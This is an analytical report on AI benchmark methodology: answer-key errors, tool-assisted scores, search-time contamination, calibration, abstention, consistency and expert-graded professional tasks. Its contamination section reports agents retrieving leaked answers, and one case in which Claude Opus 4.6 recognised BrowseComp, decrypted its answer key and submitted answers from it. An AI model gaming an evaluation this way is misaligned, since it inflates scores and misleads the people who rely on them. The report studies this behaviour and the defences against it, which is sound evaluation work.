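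The formula can also help detect memorisation. If the answer key is wrong on 15.4% of an exam's questions, a model that gets every sound question right would still have to match at least 68% of the wrong answers to score 95%. Such a score would suggest that the model had learned the key or that the audit had overestimated the errors.

### HLE-Diamond and GPQA Diamond

Many testers now use HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that HLE's makers released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as "refined and updated" and links to the exam's website and to data from the Center for AI Safety. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 (27%) include an image, about twice the share in the full exam. Because the mix of questions changed, higher scores on HLE-Diamond could come from a more accurate answer key, easier questions or better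 models.

The interpretation of Claude Fable 5.2's score of 80.2% on HLE-Diamond depends on the error rate in the answer key. If 15.4% of the answers were still wrong, the model would be right on about 95% of the questions with correct answer keys and would have little room left to improve. If the refinement had reduced the errors to 5%, it would be right on about 84% of them. Only an audit of the new selection could establish the actual error rate.

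Models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, limit how many answers in its key can be wrong. The top score Vals AI recorded was 95.45%, or nine questions missed. If that model never matched a wrong answer in the key, at most nine of the key's answers (4.5%) can be wrong. If it matched one in four of the wrong answers, as expected from guessing among four options, the limit rises to 12 (6%). These limits would not hold if the model had memorised the key.

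The leading models have almost the same score on GPQA Diamond. This might be because the answer key is wrong on a few questions, or because a few questions are very hard. To find out, testers could list the questions that most of these models miss and check whether the models agree on a different answer. Chemists, physicists and biologists would probably have only a dozen or so questions to work through again.

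## Scores when models can search the web and run code

Testers usually give expert question sets to models without outside help. Professionals look things up and use software, so developers now also publish scores for models that can search the web and run programs. These models score higher, partly because they can do the kind of research or calculation an expert would do, and partly because they sometimes find the test's answers online.

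### What "Google-proof" meant

GPQA calls its questions "Google-proof" because skilled people from other fields mostly failed them, even with web access and plenty of time. A question is search-resistant if a quick web search will not produce the answer, which depends on the searcher as well as the question. If a question says that a chemist's compounds are "on top of each other," another chemist would know what to search for, but a physicist would first have to guess that the remark is about separating substances.

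A language model is closer to the chemist's position, because it has learned the vocabulary of every field. It can also read far more than a person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a case where the model processed about 30 million tokens, roughly the length of 200 books, for a single question. People's failure to find GPQA's answers in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a model could not find them now.

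Web access hardly affects GPQA scores any more. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on the full set. (An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching and opening pages, before it answers.) The agents' accuracy was almost the same with and without the web, which suggests that they could already answer most of the questions unaided.

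### How HLE's makers removed searchable questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) required its questions to be "non-searchable". But contributors could combine published facts in non-trivial ways, so a patient reader could find the facts behind many answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes how HLE's makers looked for questions that were too easy to look up after the benchmark's release. They flagged a question if a model answered it correctly with search and incorrectly without. People then checked each flagged question and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

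The human check was necessary because a model could fail once and succeed once by chance, without having found anything. Missed answers are harder to catch, because nobody checked a question if the models overlooked a page that had the answer. The models used were the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar models, all weak by the standards of 2026.

Leading models scored about the same on HLE before and after the removal. This does not show that few searchable questions remained, because searchable questions would give little advantage to a model that cannot search.

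Han and colleagues found that search still helped a great deal. They ran HLE in May and June 2025, and Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough of the Perplexity agents, scored about three times as high with the web as without it. They then limited the agents to pages from before HLE's release, to exclude any that contained the test. Scores fell but stayed well above those without search. The date filter relied on pages' own records, so it may have included some later pages. HLE's procedure may have removed the questions that one quick search would answer, but agents can answer many of the others with longer research.

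### HLE scores with and without tools

Several developers have published HLE scores for the same model with and without tools. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. A web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* collects other companies' figures, including DeepSeek's. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the older scores for Grok 4. The last column below is calculated from these scores and shows the gain with tools divided by the share of questions the model missed without them.

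| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |

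For some models, this report has only the score with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 57.2% for the model of that name, and LLM Reference lists Moonshot's own figure of 70.0% for its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Tools narrow the differences between models. DeepSeek's model is 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 without tools and 5 points behind with them. Perhaps much of the 18-point gap came from knowledge that DeepSeek's model lacked but could look up. But each company runs its own tests, and DeepSeek may have given its model better search tools or blocked fewer web pages.

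Tools can raise scores by letting a model look up facts or run computations. An agent could learn from a paper on bird anatomy how many tendons the hummingbird's tail bone supports. Another of HLE's sample questions describes a random process on a graph, a network of points joined by lines, and asks for which of five classes of graph the process always settles into a uniform distribution. A model that can run code can test the process on thousands of small graphs and eliminate any class in which it finds a counterexample. Mathematicians often explore a problem this way before trying to prove anything.

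Some of the gain may come from letting the model use more tokens, rather than from search or code. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens, condensing its notes every 50,000. Separating these causes would require running each model with code alone, with search alone, and with neither but the same token limit.

The choice of questions also makes it harder to compare companies' scores. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often confuse scores on the full exam with scores on only the questions without images. Wang and colleagues report 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4, while Han and colleagues report 50.7%. Such a mix-up could explain the difference.

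### Finding the test's own answers

The remaining source of gains is search-time contamination, in which a model finds a test's questions or answers online while taking the test. This can happen even if the model's developers kept the test out of its training data. HLE and GPQA are on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Their makers restrict access, but other users have uploaded copies that anyone can read.

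Han and colleagues at Scale AI, one of HLE's two makers, recorded the pages that the Perplexity agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of HLE's questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA's, an agent retrieved what appeared to be a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. One agent worked out an answer to a question, then found a different answer in a copy of the dataset and gave that instead.

Questions with a leaked answer might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues asked the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leaks raised the score on the whole exam by about half a point (0.034 × 15), which is small compared with the gains in the table. In the same study, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

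The method for detecting leaks was crude. For HLE, a program counted any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", which would include an address with the word "athlete". It also missed copies on all other websites. The agents did worse when they could not see pages published after HLE's release, which suggests that some of those pages helped, but the pages could have contained new research as well as leaked answers.

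Wang and colleagues looked for leaks of six medical question sets on the wider web. Most of their results concern Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer for about a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% just before it found such a page and 79% one step later. Finding the question without the answer did not reliably raise accuracy.

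They conclude that contamination can raise scores by as much as 4%, a figure they report for a subset of HLE. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions in the subset (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which it found no trace of a test (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149, and getting all three wrong would have lowered its score by two points. The rest of the difference may be because the two groups of questions were not equally hard.

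Frequent leaks do not always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaks could have added at most three percentage points.

In research, what counts as a leak can be unclear. The agent Valyu found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in that database, but a doctor checking whether a treatment works would be right to look for those papers.

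### BrowseComp

Unlike HLE, OpenAI's BrowseComp test is designed to require search. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions and confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could answer them. BrowseComp's questions were therefore screened against models, as HLE's were, but the screening included models that could search.

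Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in a port, trained as a dentist and set their second book in a lighthouse. Anyone who had the right name could check these facts in minutes. But no web page lists novelists this way, so someone starting from the description may have to examine hundreds of people. *FALCA* (2026) describes this kind of search as rewording queries, combining evidence from different pages and rejecting candidates that meet only some of the conditions.

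*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test on the same principle, also requires each question to have only one answer, which must not change over time. It is hard to verify that an answer is the only one. Confirming that one novelist fits the description takes minutes, but ruling out every other novelist would take an enormous search.

BrowseComp is closer to some professional work than HLE is. A patent examiner looks for an earlier invention with a particular set of features, and a lawyer looks for a precedent with similar facts. However, every BrowseComp question has an answer, whereas what the examiner or lawyer is looking for may not exist, so they have to decide when to stop searching.

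OpenAI reports BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. On HLE with tools, these three models rank in the reverse order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but skill at finding information is evidently not enough for a high score on HLE. Leaked answers may also account for part of the BrowseComp scores. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the benchmark's questions and answers have spread through papers, leaderboards and published logs.

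### A model that recognised its test

In 2026 Anthropic described two BrowseComp questions that Claude Opus 4.6 answered by identifying the test they came from. According to The Decoder, after hundreds of unsuccessful searches the model flagged the question as oddly specific and possibly from a test. It then went through candidate tests, ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp.

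BrowseComp's answers were encrypted, but the method and password were in public code. The model wrote a program to decrypt them. Its web tool could not open the original file, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It needed two of them. It confirmed one with an ordinary web search and submitted the other without checking.

The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed for technical reasons, such as pages that required a login. For four questions, it kept searching for the test and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic did not treat any of this as a security problem because nobody had told the model to avoid such material.

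Two questions out of 1,266 make up less than 0.2% of the score. Still, the behaviour is harder to prevent than the leaks Han and colleagues found, where agents came across answers during an ordinary search. Encryption will not protect answers if the key is public and the model can write code.

### Blocklists, private questions and fixed collections

The most common defence is a blocklist of pages that the model may not open. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on HLE, it blocked pages known to discuss the exam. It then used Claude Opus 4.6 to check every transcript and flag answers that seemed to come from such a page. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong, even though Mythos Preview might have answered some of them correctly without the page.

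These checks usually change the score very little. After an improved check found three more cases of cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. But a blocklist only covers known pages, and new copies keep appearing. Test makers also put a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text, in their files so that developers can recognise the files and exclude them from training data. Han and colleagues found that some people had removed the string before sharing copies of HLE and GPQA.

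Private questions avoid this problem because there are no copies online for models to find. HLE has two private sets, the second drawn from contributions that arrived after the release. Comparing scores on public and unseen questions can also reveal leaks. Scale AI's *Advancing Safe and Reliable AI* reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on newly written school arithmetic problems than on a well-known public set.

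Testing a company's model on private questions usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules would have let it keep the questions. An agent with web search may also expose a private question by typing parts of it into a search engine.

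Testers can also give every agent the same fixed collection of documents. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* selects 232 BrowseComp questions answerable from English Wikipedia and has agents search only Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues also recommend closed collections because differences in scores then come from the models rather than their search engines. But a clean collection removes some of what makes research difficult, such as deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar website.

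### Whether expert work is open-book

The argument for allowing tools is that experts use them and employers expect them to. A physician checks a rare drug interaction in a database, and an engineer runs a simulation instead of solving the equations by hand. Many customers also use models that can search, so a score without tools may not reflect the performance they get.

Supporters of closed-book tests can reply that people need knowledge to search well. A physician who does not suspect that two drugs interact will not look them up, and one who knows little pharmacology may believe a bad source. In an open-book test, the model can see from the question what to look for. At work, it would often have to notice the problem first, and a closed-book score at least shows whether it has some of the knowledge needed to do so.

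Closed-book scores are also easier to compare. The web changes, so the same model could score higher next year because someone had published the answers. Han and colleagues add that sets such as HLE were not designed to test searching, and they recommend tests like BrowseComp for agents that search.

The score with tools is usually the better starting point for judging whether a model could do a particular job, if the testers have checked for leaks. The score without tools matters more where the web is not available. DeepSeek's model gets more than a quarter of its HLE score from tools, so it might do considerably worse in a hospital or laboratory that keeps its computers offline.

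## Experiments on abstaining, asking for information and consistency

A model taking GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with or without tools, gets complete questions and is marked right or wrong on each. A professional also has to decide whether to answer, notice when a fact is missing, and reach the same conclusion when given the same problem again. Researchers have tested these skills by changing how answers are marked, removing parts of questions, and asking the same question several times.

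### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns nothing. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and zero for declining. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, partly because developers try to do well on the main tests, nearly all of which reward guessing. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten popular tests and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, gave no credit for "I don't know".

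If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the expected score from answering with probability *p* of being correct is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To ensure that guessing raises the expected score only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it can expect to gain 0.6 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

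The marking scheme can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, one model might answer 60 out of 100 questions, all correctly, and decline the other 40. Another might answer 55 correctly without guessing, then guess on the remaining 45 and get nine of those right. The second model leads by 64 to 60 on plain accuracy. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first model still has 60 points, and the second has 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

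### Confidence on HLE

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* also compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy on HLE. It reports a calibration error of 89% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1 at launch. A model with GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% would have an error of about 89% if it claimed 92% confidence in every answer. The later GPT-5 had an error of 50%.

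Screening out questions that models answered correctly probably exaggerated the calibration errors reported at HLE's launch. A perfectly calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of 1,000 answers will get about 800 right. If the testers discard those 800 questions and the model repeats its other answers, it will be wrong every time while still reporting 80% confidence, so its calibration error will rise from zero to 80%. The four models with the highest errors on HLE were all used in the screening. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not, was about as accurate as o1 but had an error of 75%. That is still very poor, so screening explains only part of the overconfidence.

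Training can also cause poor calibration. In one experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding a model only for correct answers raised its accuracy from 9% to 17%, but also raised its calibration error from 51% to 81%. Most of the rewards that took account of both correctness and confidence brought the error below 16%, with accuracy between 17% and 22%. Good calibration is of little use without knowledge, as shown by a model trained with a reward based only on log loss, a standard measure of calibration. It got nothing right, but its calibration error was only 0.5% because it had almost no confidence in its answers.

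### Wrong answers and refusals on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions about fields such as law, health, business and software, counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered partially. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, and answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

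The figures below for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from the launch paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and those for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The wrong answers, the first two net scores and the last hallucination rate were calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
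| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 abstained less often and gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly than either and almost never abstained.

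When Claude Fable 5.2 does not get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than abstaining. But there are far fewer such questions, so a user would get about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 49 from GPT-5. The 2026 version of the test also left out questions that most models could answer, so the real improvement is probably larger. Progress has been fast even on the new version, where the highest net score in late October was 48 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

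Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

### Questions with something missing

A model that knows its subject perfectly can also be right to decline, because the question may leave out information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't state its weight, so the dose can't be calculated.

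Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some had a false premise, and others had no known answer or depended on personal opinion. The researchers also took questions that begin with a description of the situation from GPQA Diamond, MMLU's mathematics sections and the school mathematics set GSM8K, and deleted everything before the final question. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, said what was missing or declined to answer. A small language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

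Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. In two openly available reasoning models, training to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average compared with the models they were built from. Both were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. When a question lacked necessary details, they often invented them and gave a definite answer.

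Giving the reasoning models more time made their answers to complete questions more accurate, but it did not improve abstention and made it worse on one set. Their written reasoning often included doubts, yet the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded definite answers, which fits the argument about guessing. Instructions on when to abstain helped considerably.

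The findings show that higher scores on complete questions can come with worse judgement about incomplete ones, though results for o1 were mixed when the researchers varied how long it reasoned. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the findings don't show that this is still true of the leading models, some of which now decline factual questions very readily.

A doctor who notices that a fact is missing normally asks for it. MediQ, a test from 2024, withholds part of a patient's case from an exam question and lets the model question a simulated patient. Kirichenko and colleagues used these incomplete cases to test only whether models would abstain, and the models almost never did. A clinician who made a diagnosis on so little information would be dangerous, even with an excellent exam score.

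HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, includes some in which a good reply has to ask for more context. Its physician-written rubrics can give marks for requesting the particular fact that matters. This is a better measure than counting refusals, because "I need more information" is of little use if the model can't identify what information it needs. But HealthBench grades a single reply, so it doesn't test how the model uses the patient's answer. Testing that requires a person or program to play the patient, which is partly why APEX-Accounting dropped such tasks.

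### Problems that nobody has stated

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 tasks that supply all the facts but don't say what kind of problem they present. Most of the tasks are based on real incidents. In one, the model has to write a performance improvement plan for an employee who is a protected whistleblower. Listing the employee's shortcomings, as the request suggests, would miss the legal risk.

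In another task, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a demand for 60 days of exclusive negotiation. A buyer has the most reason to set such terms if it thinks the company is worth more than the offer. Models tended to value the company from its cash flows and overlook this clue.

A response scores zero if it fails any of the criteria for recognising the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing on 27.9% of the tasks. Responses that passed met about 83% of the quality criteria on average. Those that failed still met roughly half of these criteria, even though they addressed the wrong problem. When asked directly, the models could explain the relevant concept, such as why a deadline can reveal a buyer's private valuation, but they did not apply it unprompted.

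This is some of the clearest evidence that knowledge can fail to carry over to work, because the models knew the same concepts they failed to apply. Every model could run code, so weak arithmetic does not explain the failures. However, Maloo chose situations that at first seem to call for the wrong analysis, which makes failure more common than in ordinary office work. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic and difficult for a senior person, so some experienced managers would presumably fail too. Claude models released since Opus 4.6 may do better.

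### Judgement when doctors disagree

Some medical schools use script concordance tests, which are built around the kind of expert disagreement that HLE's makers tried to exclude. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns a new fact and says how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, usually on a five-point scale. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions. The candidate's mark for an answer is the number of panel members who gave it, divided by the number who gave the most popular answer.

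In a hypothetical case, a patient with sudden breathlessness may have a blood clot in the lung, and the candidate is asked how learning that she has just taken a long flight changes the likelihood of a clot. Of 15 doctors, nine say that a clot is now somewhat more likely, four say much more likely, and two see no change. The candidate gets a full mark for answering "somewhat more likely", 4/9 of a mark for "much more likely" and 2/9 for "no change".

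The method credits reasonable minority opinions and tests whether someone gives new evidence the right weight, which a single correct diagnosis cannot show. But if panels rarely choose the ends of the scale, a candidate can earn many partial marks by always answering near the middle. If the panel shares an outdated belief, candidates earn full marks for agreeing with it. The test also supplies both the diagnosis and the new fact, so it does not measure whether candidates would think of either themselves.

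### Easy questions, several times over

Scores on expert question sets usually measure how often a model is right on one attempt. A person who relies on a model for routine work also needs to know whether it will be right every time. If a model gets 97% of tasks right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting ten right in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, and its chance of getting a hundred right in a row is about 5%.

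*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency on tasks that most people find easy. The Google DeepMind test has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. In one prompt, the model counts the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. In another, it lists the colours of particular letters in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. When they had to get every repeat of every variant in a group right, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so the errors came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model comes from one of Google's competitors.

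The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Its makers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a lawyer who works with text has less reason to worry about these failures than an engineer who wants a model to read drawings.

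Inconsistency appears on specialist questions too. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) covers 161 tasks in interpreting scientific images, and each model tries every task three times. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. Many models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were much more consistent. A score for the best of three attempts would not show that difference, which would affect a laboratory that runs an analysis only once.

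### Rescoring closed questions

Defenders of closed questions can reply that most of these faults come from how answers are marked. Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the established tests and adding an instruction to each question that states the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. Some human exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, including Indian university entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT.

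Artificial Analysis has applied a related idea to HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions, adding an option to decline. The model gives a probability *p* to its chosen answer. With *c* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, its Artificial Analysis score for the question is:

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

A model that is 90% confident gets 99.5 points if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, it gets 92 points if it is right and 32 if it is wrong.

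The formula comes from averaging over every possible threshold. At a threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one scores −*t*, which keeps the penalty in the same proportion as before. A model with confidence *p* answers at every threshold below *p*, so its total over those thresholds is *p* − *p*²/2 for a right answer and −*p*²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives *c* − (*p* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this formula as a training reward. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*, so a model does best by reporting its real confidence.

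This marking would measure calibration and the ability to decline. The best-known scores do not use it yet, since the main index from Artificial Analysis still counts only accuracy on HLE-Diamond. The index that uses the formula mostly ranks small, cheap models that choose from fixed options.

Whether to state the confidence threshold is harder to decide. Kalai and colleagues want it in the instructions, because if the penalty is hidden, no single model will be best for every purpose. But a model that obeys a stated threshold may just be following instructions well, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training models to do this. At work, a pharmacist is not given a number and has to judge from the stakes how sure to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore did not reveal the scoring rule to the products it tested, which answer questions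 from a collection of documents. A wrong answer lost four points, so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 80%.

Testers can measure consistency by repeating and rewording the closed questions they already have. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this with 120 questions, reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes-or-no questions. A model scores zero on a question if its preferred answer changes. This takes more computing time but needs no new expert knowledge.

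A closed test could also include incomplete questions and give credit for saying that the answer cannot be determined. These would test whether a model notices missing information, but not whether it asks for the right fact or uses the reply well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that classifying answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedging and asking questions, and treats all errors as equally serious. Changing how answers are marked cannot test whether a model would recognise a problem on its own, because the question's author has already stated the problem.

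## Question scores compared with expert-graded professional work

Since 2025, several groups have tested models by giving them professional tasks and grading the finished report, spreadsheet, design or legal memo. These grades are the best available check on whether a model's score on expert questions reflects professional competence. But the tests have very different standards, and the same model can look almost as good as a professional on one and nearly useless on another.

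### Work that graders prefer to a professional's

To choose the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings, for a total of 44, from financial analysts to audio and video technicians. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, and people reviewed each task at least three times.

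For 220 of these tasks, other people from the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and from a professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's, the highest share of the seven models in the 2025 launch paper.

Two graders agreed on 71% of the comparisons, so the result often depended on who did the grading. An average over hundreds of comparisons is much steadier than a single verdict, but it cannot remove a preference that most graders share. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

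A model's work can beat a professional's mediocre version without being good enough for a client, and work that loses to an excellent version may still be usable. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on following instructions and calculating correctly. A win counts the same whether it comes from layout or calculations, though a bank would usually care more about the calculations.

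Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has more recent results for the same 220 tasks. A panel of judges compares the models' deliverables with each other, and the results are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance of a win. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1830. On the usual Elo scale, this 36-point gap means that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. The scale's fixed point is a DeepSeek model rather than a professional, so the ratings do not show how often Claude Opus 5.5 would beat a human expert.

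### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has a stricter standard. Its 240 finished projects came mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and include architectural drawings, product designs, animated videos and computer games. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

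The model gets the freelancer's brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Of the deliverables, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

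The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is likely when nearly every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The real evaluators were not guessing, because random votes at that rate would have produced a majority for fewer than 0.3% of the deliverables, whereas the six agents averaged about 1.75%. Still, the 94.4% figure is weak evidence of whether evaluators would agree on good work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex.

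The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher rates for newer models: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the increase to July 2026 and puts the highest rate at 16.1%. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 still completed only about 38 of the 240 projects to the required standard.

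### Work that meets a list of requirements

Other tests grade work with a rubric or a program instead of an overall verdict. Mercor, a company that connects experts with AI developers, built APEX-Agents around investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals each spent five to ten days acting out a client project (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). They took roles such as partner and associate, sent each other emails, and made spreadsheets and slides. The 33 projects produced an average of 166 files each, and the professionals then wrote 480 tasks that require a model to work with those files.

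Each task has about four criteria, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash marks each criterion as met or not met, and its marks matched those of human experts in 98.5% of 747 cases. When the test came out in January 2026, the highest score was 24.0%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on a revised version. The revision may account for some of the increase, but models clearly became much better at this kind of work during 2026.

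Many APEX-Agents tasks are still closed questions. In one, the model must use a valuation spreadsheet and a set of accounts to find a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. Only 12% of the tasks require the model to create or edit a file. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival test, criticises the investment banking tasks for taking people 1.36 hours on average and typically having fewer than three grading criteria. However, Vidgen and colleagues noted when they published the tasks that reaching a single figure can require updating many others first.

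Mercor's earlier test, APEX-1, includes medicine and consists of text requests that the model answers in one reply. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 led APEX-1 with 75.6% but was not among the top five on APEX-Agents.

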